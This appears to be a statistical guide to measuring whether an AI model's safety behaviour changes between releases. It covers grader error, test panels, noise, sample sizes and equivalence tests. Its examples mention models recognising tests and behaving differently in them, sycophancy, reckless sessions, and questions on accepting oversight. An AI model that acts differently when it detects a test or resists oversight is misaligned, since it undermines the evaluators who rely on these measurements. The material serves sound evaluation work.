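Grader error distorts the measured rate far more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of sessions, and the grader catches 90% of faulty sessions but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Among 100,000 sessions, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 healthy ones, an observed rate of about 1.09%. If the fault becomes twice as common, the grader flags 180 faulty sessions and 998 healthy ones, and the observed rate rises to about 1.18%. An increase in the grader's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would raise the observed rate by about as much with no change in the model. The practical solution is to have people read all the flagged sessions, because the number of confirmed cases then doubles from 90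 to 180.

### Validate the grader on each version

To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, people label a random sample of sessions without seeing the grader's labels. If they often disagree with each other, Microsoft's *Track quality over time* advises rewriting the check to describe something easier to observe. "States that the premise is false" is easier to apply than "handles the premise well".

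A grader can agree with people often, or label consistently, and still make many errors. In the running example, a grader that labels every session "corrected" agrees with people 80% of the time, but its specificity is zero. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, yet it caught only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful, though it labelled none of the correct answers harmful. When the model trained entirely on harmful advice answered with reasoning switched off, the grader labelled 54% of its answers harmful. If the grader missed the same fraction there, the true figure would be about 70%.

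A correction based on few human labels is imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 200 labels, 160 on corrected sessions and 40 on uncorrected ones, the invented assistant's corrected rate is 80%, give or take about 5 points, however many more sessions the grader scores. That margin is as large as the drop threshold. Using the 200 labels alone would be only slightly less precise. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, and none beat the human labels alone, though the stronger ones came closer.

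Kaplan argues that comparing versions cancels a grader's biases if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. The constant part of the error does cancel, although J still shrinks the difference. But the errors may not stay the same. Suppose a candidate still corrects 80% of false premises but moves the correction to the last sentence of its response, and the grader's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The observed rate falls from 74% to 66%, as it did when the assistant got 10 points worse. Correcting this rate with the old sensitivity wrongly gives 70%, while the new sensitivity gives the correct 80%.

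*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two graders scored answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

| Gemma minus Qwen, biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
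| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse. PPI++ starts from the rate in the human-labelled sessions, then adjusts it using the gap between the grader's rate on all sessions and its rate on the labelled ones. It got the direction right but exaggerated the difference. In mathematics, the two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points and the graders' error rates looked similar for both, but the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, either of which would have triggered a review under the 5-point rule.

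These models come from different companies, and successive versions of one model may be more alike. But a new version often changes its style, which can cause grading errors. Lee and colleagues show that old calibration labels remain usable when the true rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Checking this requires new human labels on the candidate's own sessions. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity, J and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. A difference near zero is reassuring but does not guarantee a sound comparison, as the mathematics result shows. Replacing the grader partway through a series also changes the error rates.

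### Build grader error into the pass mark

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address a slightly different problem: how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. People label a small set of sessions, which gives the grader's true-positive rate (TPR, the share of real failures it flags) and its false-positive rate (FPR, the share of good sessions it flags by mistake). The tolerance then translates into a limit on the share of sessions the grader may flag:

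limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × tolerance

For the invented assistant, a tolerance of 25% failures corresponds to the 75% line that triggers review. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the limit on flagged sessions is 30%. Feng and colleagues then lower it to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader. With 10,000 graded sessions, the same 200 human labels and a 5% risk of passing a model that should fail, the limit becomes about 26.4%. The grader would flag about 26% of sessions from an assistant that still corrects 80% of false premises, so that assistant could easily fail by chance. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the limit would be 29.2%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap", and more human labels narrow it.

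They also derive a condition for when the grader is worth using. In this example, a grader that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad sessions gives a more powerful test than the human labels alone, but one that is right 85% of the time gives a weaker test and is better ignored. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept wrongful passes near the intended 5%. Methods related to PPI++ often recognised good models more reliably, but they do not show what kind of mistakes the grader makes. The guarantee is less dependable for rare failures or tiny labelled sets, and it assumes that people agree on the right label. Reusing the calibration labels to choose between graders makes wrongful passes more likely, so it is better to use separate data for that choice.

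When labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the grader's assumed error rates to a range that the available labels make plausible. Doing this separately for sessions where the grader is more and less confident cut the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative. The method introduces some bias if the range is wrong.

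*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain grader search the web and, if that doesn't help, pass the case to a person. This limits the error rate among the cases the grader decides, but somebody has to label the rest. If 50 of the 500 eligible sessions go to a person and the assistant corrected only 20 of them, leaving those 50 out would raise its measured correction rate from 80% to 84%.

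## Build a series that stays comparable

Even a well-validated grader will produce a misleading trend if the sessions it scores change from one version to the next. A developer can take those sessions from a fixed panel (a set of prompts or scenarios that every version runs unchanged) or from live traffic (whatever real users send).

A panel uses the same inputs for every version, so a difference between two versions can come only from the versions, the grader or chance. It also works before release, when a candidate has no users. But panels become less reliable with age. For example, a question about why a minister resigned no longer contains a false premise once the minister has resigned. Panel items can also leak into training data. Suppose a fifth of the invented assistant's panel has leaked and the candidate gets all of those items right, while its rate on the rest has fallen from 80%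 to 74%. Its panel score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 74% = 79.2%, so a real drop of 6 points looks like a drop of less than one. Comparing scores on the old items with scores on new ones written to the same recipe reveals the gap. Anthropic limits what it publishes about the scenarios in its main behavioural test, because future models might learn from them to recognise the test.

Panels also saturate, meaning that nearly every version passes nearly every item. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting some of its AI research tasks because they no longer separated recent models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives figures for a panel that OpenAI built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly. For extremist content, four successive GPT-5 models each had a 0.0% failure rate on the panel, while the rate in live ChatGPT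 traffic varied between 0.1 and 4.6 cases per 100,000 turns. For sexual content, the panel failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. Either users had begun to ask for different things, or the panel missed the cases that got worse.

Live traffic is more realistic than traditional tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess whether transcripts came from a test, it said yes for at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests and only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. But nobody controls what users send, and the mix changes with world events, new tools, the season and changes in privacy settings. The OpenAI sample also leaves out temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files.

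Keeping both sources makes a change easier to explain. If the invented assistant's rate falls in live traffic but not on the panel, the developer should look for a change in users' questions, or for a kind of false premise that the panel lacks. If it falls only on the panel, the affected items may be rare in real use. If it falls in both, the new version is the likely cause, provided that the grader has not changed.

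### How a changing mix creates a false drop

Suppose the assistant corrects 90% of false premises in direct questions and 60% of those in writing tasks. Questions make up 70% of eligible sessions and writing tasks the rest, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. The next version behaves the same way, but users now send equal numbers of questions and writing tasks. The overall rate falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%, which is low enough to trigger a review.

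The remedy is to calculate both versions' rates as if the mix had stayed the same. Statisticians call this standardisation:

standardised rate = sum over task types of (fixed share of the type × rate within the type)

| Version | Questions | Writing tasks | Share of questions | Raw rate | Standardised to 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous | 90% | 60% | 70% | 81% | 81% |
| Next, same behaviour | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% | 81% |
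| Next, worse behaviour | 84% | 54% | 90% | 81% | 75% |

The last row is the more dangerous case. This version is 6 points worse at both kinds of task, but the raw rate does not change because users happen to send it mostly questions, which are easier.

The fixed mix has to be chosen before anyone sees the results, because the choice can decide the outcome when task types move in opposite directions. Suppose a new version corrects 96% of false premises in questions, up from 90%, but only 48% in writing tasks, down from 60%. Its standardised rate rises from 81% to 81.6% if the mix is 70% questions and 30% writing tasks, but falls from 69% to 62.4% if those shares are reversed. Showing the rate for each task type next to the total keeps the loss visible under either mix.

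Standardisation corrects only for the task types that the log records. If medical questions get harder but the log has a single category for medicine, the false drop remains. Small groups can also make the standardised rate unstable. With only 20 writing tasks in the sample, each one moves the rate by 1.5 points. A task type that is new since the previous version has no earlier rate to compare with, so it needs its own line.

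The raw rate is still worth publishing. In the second row of the table, users do receive fewer corrections than before, and the release was part of the cause if the new version attracted the extra writing tasks. The review rule requires the standardised rate because it shows whether the assistant's behaviour changed.

### Rates move between releases too

A trend series with one point per release hides variation within each release. Williams and colleagues compared changes within and between deployments using weekly rates from live ChatGPT traffic between August 2025 and January 2026, which covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They measured each change as a ratio, so doubling and halving both count as a factor of two. For the median behaviour, the variation within a single deployment was larger than the change from one deployment to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments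 was larger, so the largest shifts tended to arrive with new models.

The researchers warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other changes while the models were in use. Since a new system prompt makes a new version, some of the variation within a deployment is variation between versions that shared a name. Chance probably also contributes. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or some 14,000 a week if spread evenly. Disallowed violent content occurred in 7.7 of every 100,000 turns, which is about one case a week, so a second case would double that week's rate. The finding therefore gives only weak support to the idea that a fixed model drifts, but it is good evidence that a single week, or even a month, is a poor baseline for judging the next release.

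This problem is harder for outsiders, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports one case. The study used 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, a test of how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, mania and pseudoscience. A second model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. SpiralBench's own run was in mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated it in early October. The model behind the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in October.

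According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. The researchers also tested ChatGPT-4o through its own API name on both dates, and its scores hardly changed, so the simulated user and the grader are unlikely to have caused the reversal. With 14 conversations per run, the size of the change is uncertain, but noise alone is unlikely to have reversed a tenfold imbalance.

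The same study shows that a panel run through the API may not measure how a model behaves in the chat product. Human graders counted ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviours, weighted by severity, and the score averaged 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the product. The model referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the product. The gap was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which scored slightly higher in the product. A developer can avoid this problem by running the panel through the product, with its real system prompt and filters. Kirgis and colleagues had to do this by hand, with research assistants copying messages between windows, so their sample is small.

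Two tests run two months apart cannot show when a model changed, or whether it changed and then changed back between them. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that outside researchers should probe models daily or weekly and keep the answers. Their main reason is that nobody can put a new question to last month's model. They add that answers also depend on the software around the model and, increasingly, on stored information about the user.

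Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, sends the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose, then returned to normal a week later. A monthly check would have had about a three in four chance of missing the rise, and a comparison only at each release would almost certainly have missed it. Metaxa and Engler call these results preliminary and say they cannot establish a cause. A change in company policy is one possibility.

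Frequent probing is expensive. Metaxa and Engler's early work suggests that each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. Running one prompt for each of 300 topics 20 times a week takes 312,000 calls a year per model, before adding other languages or devices. Metaxa and Engler ask companies for cheaper research access and legislators for protection against lawsuits. A developer has neither problem with its own model, and running a small panel of prompts on the current version every week would reveal unannounced changes.

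### When the grader, the panel or the prompt has to change

The measurement setup changes at some point in any long series. When part of it changes, the developer needs at least one measurement that differs from another only in that part.

When a new grader replaces an old one, the best method is to rescore stored sessions with the new grader. Suppose the assistant truly corrects 80% of false premises and the candidate 74%. The old grader classifies 90% of both corrected and uncorrected sessions correctly, and the new grader 95%.

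| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Candidate | 69.2% | 71.6% |

A developer who scores only the candidate with the new grader compares its 71.6% with the previous version's old score of 74.0% and sees a fall of 2.4 points. Rescoring the previous version's sessions with the new grader raises that score to 77.0%, so the fall is 5.4 points, which triggers a review. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI similarly had to recompute the GPT-5 figures for its panel of difficult prompts after the graders changed.

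When the grader changes, rescoring each older version is more accurate than adding a fixed correction to the old figures, as long as the transcripts still exist. A fixed correction works only for versions with rates near the one at which the developer measured the gap between graders. Suppose the new grader scores one version 3 points higher than the old grader did. For an older version that truly corrected 60%, the two graders would report 58% and 59%, a gap of only 1 point, so adding 3 points would be wrong.

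Stored sessions cannot provide a baseline for a new panel, because the previous version never answered the new questions. The developer needs an overlap run, in which the previous version answers both panels. If it scores 80% on the old panel and 65% on a harder new one, 65% becomes the baseline for the candidate. If the developer replaces only a fifth of the questions at each release, consecutive versions share most of the panel, and the developer can calculate the change on the shared questions alone.

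Sometimes the system prompt changes together with the weights. Users will meet the new combination, so the release decision should rest on that. To find the cause of a drop, though, the developer has to run the mixed combinations too:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 80% | 75% |
| New weights | 80% | 74% |

In this example the new prompt accounts for nearly all of the loss, so retraining the model would waste effort. The reasoning setting needs the same care. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. When this model reasoned before answering, Kaplan found no difference between it and a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If a developer changes the default setting between releases, they should run the panel on both versions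 at both settings.

Some changes are harder to isolate, such as an update to the model that plays the user. To detect them, the developer can keep an older version available as an anchor and rerun it with every candidate. The anchor's weights, system prompt and settings stay fixed, so if its rate changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test setup has changed. ChatGPT-4o roughly served this purpose in the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, although its API name could also have pointed to a new snapshot. If the assistant searches the web, the anchor also needs stored search results.

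Reruns also correct mistakes in earlier results. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once) even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and published the updated scores beside the new model's.

Sometimes none of this is possible because the provider has withdrawn the old model or the developer has deleted the transcripts, and the series then has a break. The chart should leave the points on either side unconnected and note what changed. There is also no comparable earlier score for the 5-point rule, so the developer should decide beforehand how to handle a candidate in that case. Sending it to review is the cautious choice, because treating a missing comparison as a pass would let anyone avoid a review by changing the grader.

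### Anthropic's behavioural audit as a series

Anthropic publishes one of the most detailed behavioural series of any developer, but it changes the test setup for almost every edition. In its automated audit, an investigator model probes the model under test in a simulated scenario. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tool results and rewind the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic reports the scores in the system cards it publishes with its models.

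| | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model released | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 5 |
| Scenarios | About 1,150 | About 1,600 |
| Sessions per model | 2,300 | About 3,200 |
| Investigators | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 and a Mythos model |
| Judge | The same model as the investigator | Mythos 5 |
| Definition of sycophancy | Excessive praise or validation of bad ideas | Excessive praise, agreement or contrition |

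The change in the last row is easy to miss because the heading on the chart stays the same, but a model that apologises too much could score worse for sycophancy in July than in April. The growth in scenarios also affects the average, because the judge scores every session on every dimension that could apply. Suppose 300 of the 1,150 scenarios bring out sycophancy and score 4, while the others score 1. The average is 1.78. Adding 450 scenarios on other subjects, all scoring 1, lowers it to 1.56 without any change in the model.

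For both cards, Anthropic therefore ran the current audit on the comparison models instead of copying their old scores. In July, it ran about 3,200 sessions on each model and found that Opus 5 did better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In April, it also made an overlap run, doing the whole audit once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a much more effective investigator than its predecessors, but using it alone would have meant that the new model investigated and judged itself. The detailed findings differed, but no measure showed Mythos Preview significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other.

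Rerunning older models still leaves some bias. Some April scenarios continued real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model would look safer than it was if it was equally reckless but in different situations. The company expected any such effect to be small and mainly to favour Sonnet 4.6, whose sessions it had not used. Any panel built from earlier versions' failures, including OpenAI's difficult prompts, carries the same risk.

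Readers can use later cards to check whether a ranking holds. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore still ranked above Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, as it had in July.

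The size of the changes is harder to track over a longer period. The July card's main comparisons leave out Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the older models in the April audit, so readers cannot tell how much the new scenarios and new judge shifted the scale. Rerunning one old model in every edition would let readers measure that shift, and would take about 3,200 sessions each time.

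## Separate a real drop from noise

Two measurements of an unchanged version will differ, even in a carefully kept series. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and one batch of sessions may be harder than another. A null test measures how much difference chance alone produces. The developer samples the same version twice, scores both samples in the usual way and compares the rates. Any difference between them is noise because the version hasn't changed.

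*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes a small null test in which the company Verne gave an unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same 150 school maths problems ten times in one day. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Scores differed by 3 points or more in 10 of the 45 pairs of runs, so treating a difference of that size as a real change in the model would often have been wrong.

Kaplan did this on a larger scale, with 40 model configurations that each answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need), the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. Ten such cases would have meant the intervals were too narrow. Forty tests are only a rough check, though, because a true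 false-alarm rate above 10% could also produce 2 out of 40.

A null test, which compares two samples from the same unmodified model, can pick up noise that the standard formulas leave out. Kaplan found that readings of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Splitting one day's log in half would never show this, so the two samples should differ in time and hardware as much as the samples in the real comparison will. A null test doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, because a biased grader is equally wrong about both samples.

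### How many sessions a 5-point drop needs

For independent sessions, the standard error gives the typical size of the noise in the difference between two rates:

standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of eligible sessions. If both versions of the invented assistant correct 80% of false premises and the developer has 400 eligible sessions from each, the standard error is √(0.16/400 + 0.16/400), or 2.83 percentage points.

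When nothing has changed, 95% of observed differences lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is 5.5 points here. A test at the 5% level calls a difference significant only if it is larger than that. But a true drop of exactly 5.5 points would pass the test only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed drop as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

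minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

| Eligible sessions per version | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

With 400 sessions per version, a test can reliably detect a change of about 8 points, but a true 5-point drop would be significant only 42% of the time. Detecting a 5-point drop reliably takes roughly 1,000 sessions per version. Only 5% of the assistant's sessions contain a false premise, so collecting 1,000 that do means logging about 20,000 per version. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many sessions.

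The previous version has often been in use for months and has a much larger log, but the extra sessions have limited benefit. With 10,000 eligible sessions from the previous version and 400 from the candidate, the minimum detectable change is still 5.7 points, nearly all of it due to the candidate's small sample.

The 80% power level is a convention. Kaplan notes that monitoring calls for higher power when missing a problem is the worse error, and that 90% power makes the detectable change 1.16 times as large with the same number of sessions. At 90% power, the assistant's developer would need about 1,350 sessions per version to detect a 5-point change.

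Much of this practice in AI evaluation goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought standard methods from the experimental sciences to a field that mostly reported scores without error bars. Miller gives an example with two fictional models. One scores higher on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and lower on the third, by 2.5 points. Only the 2.5-point difference is statistically significant, because the third test has 5,000 questions and therefore a much smaller standard error. Miller also calculates that, under favourable but reasonable assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference.

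### Give both versions the same prompts

Miller's figure is lower than the table above would suggest because it assumes that both models answer the same questions. Suppose the previous version and the candidate each answer a fixed panel of 400 prompts:

| | Candidate corrects | Candidate does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version corrects | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Previous version does not | 20 | 60 | 80 |
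| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The rate falls from 80% to 75%. On 340 of the prompts the two versions did equally well, so how hard those prompts are has no effect on the difference. All the information about the change is in the other 60. If *b* is the share of prompts that only the previous version corrected and *c* the share that only the candidate did,

paired standard error = √( (*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n* )

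With *b* at 10% and *c* at 5%, the standard error is 1.92 points, so the 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points. Treating the same results as two separate samples gives a standard error of 2.95 points and an interval from a rise of 0.8 to a drop of 10.8, so only the paired analysis finds a significant drop. At this level of disagreement, about 460 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point change. The paired analysis needs the result for each prompt, which is another reason to keep more than totals.

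*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures how much pairing helps, using question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models. It separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, which was usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

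Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. For the invented assistant, 400 prompts would give a standard error of 2 points, and detecting a 5-point change would take about 500 prompts. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so a null test should confirm the rule before anyone relies on it for a behaviour such as refusal.

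Repeating the same questions cannot reveal data noise. Wang imagines two models that never vary their answers. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Reruns would show no noise, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. The published error bars for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated them to account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, and the new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A panel of false premises stands in for everything users might ask, so its error bars should also account for the choice of prompts.

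At temperature zero, Arnob's accuracy range shrank from 4.7 points to 0.67, but Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise unless the lower temperature is the setting under study. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above 50% and incorrectly on the rest. The prediction noise disappears, but the data noise rises by the same amount, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The developer would also be testing a version of the model that users never use.

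### Count questions, not paraphrases

The formulas above assume independent observations. Ten paraphrases of the question about Australia's capital are not ten independent tests, since a model that knows the answer to one will probably know it for all. Turns in one session have the same problem, and so do sessions from one user. With groups of *m* related observations, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

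design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation within a group

Suppose a panel has 100 false premises, each paraphrased ten ways, and replies to the same premise have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. In an unpaired comparison, the minimum detectable change is 9.6 points, instead of the 5 points it would be if all 1,000 replies were independent.

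Miller found large effects of this kind in real tests of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On a maths test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages, allowing for the repeated questions nearly doubled the standard error.

One remedy is to resample whole groups, as Kaplan does. A computer draws question groups at random with replacement, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together, until it has as many groups as the original panel. It calculates the difference between the two versions on this new panel. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. For live traffic, the developer would resample users instead, so that one heavy user isn't counted as hundreds of independent people.

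### What one well-documented instrument could detect

Kaplan's study shows what precision a modest panel can achieve. It has 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on accepting human oversight, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 single questions that make harmful requests. The two models were Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the minimum detectable changes, in points, for comparisons that showed little or no change:

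| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

On self-interest, the same 30 questions were about three times as precise for Qwen with reasoning on as for Llama. Much of this difference comes from the starting rate. Qwen gave the desired answer about 95% of the time and Llama about 63%, and a rate near either end of the scale varies less by chance. A 5-point rule would be workable for Qwen but close to guesswork for Llama, where Kaplan estimates that the noisier comparisons would need up to 140 questions. On the harmful requests, the panel would usually fail to detect a 10-point rise in compliance.

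Kaplan also broke down the noise by source. The classifier that graded the replies accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability on self-interest, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision but a better grader would barely help.

Messing's results seem to contradict this. In a set of 141 responses to safety prompts, differences connected with the choice of judge model accounted for 73% of the variance. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around one judge's results. On votes from Chatbot Arena, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons.

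Kaplan had the same classifier score the same replies twice to measure its consistency, while Messing replaced the judge to measure how much the score depends on the choice of judge. Kaplan's figure is more relevant to a release decision that compares two versions with one grader, provided the grader treats both versions alike. Messing's is more relevant to a claim such as "this assistant corrects 80% of false premises". Messing's proposed design for the safety test used three judges and three prompt wordings, which roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost.

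### When "no significant change" hides a drop

If a developer has 400 sessions per version and the correction rate goes from 80% to 78%, the difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that nothing changed. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading a non-significant result as no change one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A small or noisy sample can produce a non-significant result even when there is a real change, so a developer who treats non-significance as a pass could approve every candidate by testing each one on such a sample.

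An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a change large enough to matter. The developer first sets that size, say 5 points in either direction, and then tests the hypotheses that the rate fell by at least 5 points and that it rose by at least 5. If the developer can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any change is smaller than 5 points. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

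The same 2-point fall can lead to three different conclusions:

| Sessions per version | 95% interval for the change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −7.6 to +3.6 | −6.7 to +2.7 | Unresolved: a fall of more than 5 points is possible |
| 1,500 | −4.9 to +0.9 | −4.4 to +0.4 | No change detected, and any fall is under 5 points |
| 4,000 | −3.8 to −0.2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | A real fall, but under 5 points |

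For a wanted behaviour, only the lower end of the interval matters, since nobody needs protection from an improvement.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for each null result, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. One fine-tuned Qwen model showed no detectable change on self-interest, with a bound of 2.9 points, although that holds only with reasoning on. Another, tested with reasoning off, also showed no significant change, but its bound was 9.2 points. An ordinary summary would report both as "no significant difference", even though the second model's score could have fallen by almost twice the 5-point threshold.

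The limit should be based on what would matter in use. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), the guide Kaplan follows, recommends setting it in advance. Kaplan admits to not fixing the 5-point reference before taking the measurements. A developer who already has a written drop threshold can use that as the limit.

### Rare behaviours and the rule of three

Some behaviours are so rare that a test finds none at all. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of *n* independent sessions without a single case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

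(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion to 1975. If 30,000 sessions contain no confirmed cases, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 1 in 10,000. One confirmed case raises that limit to about 1 in 6,300.

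*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that readers who see "zero events" should ask how thoroughly people looked for them. The same question applies to graders. If a grader catches only 60% of real cases, 30,000 sessions without an alert give a limit of 1 in 6,000. Only eligible sessions count, so 30,000 ordinary chats are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when someone gives it a password. The limit also applies to only one session. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that evaluators need a further model of the consequences of failures to turn it into a limit for a long series of attempts.

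Comparing two versions on a rare behaviour is much harder than setting a limit for one. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, detecting that a fault's rate had doubled from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 sessions per version.

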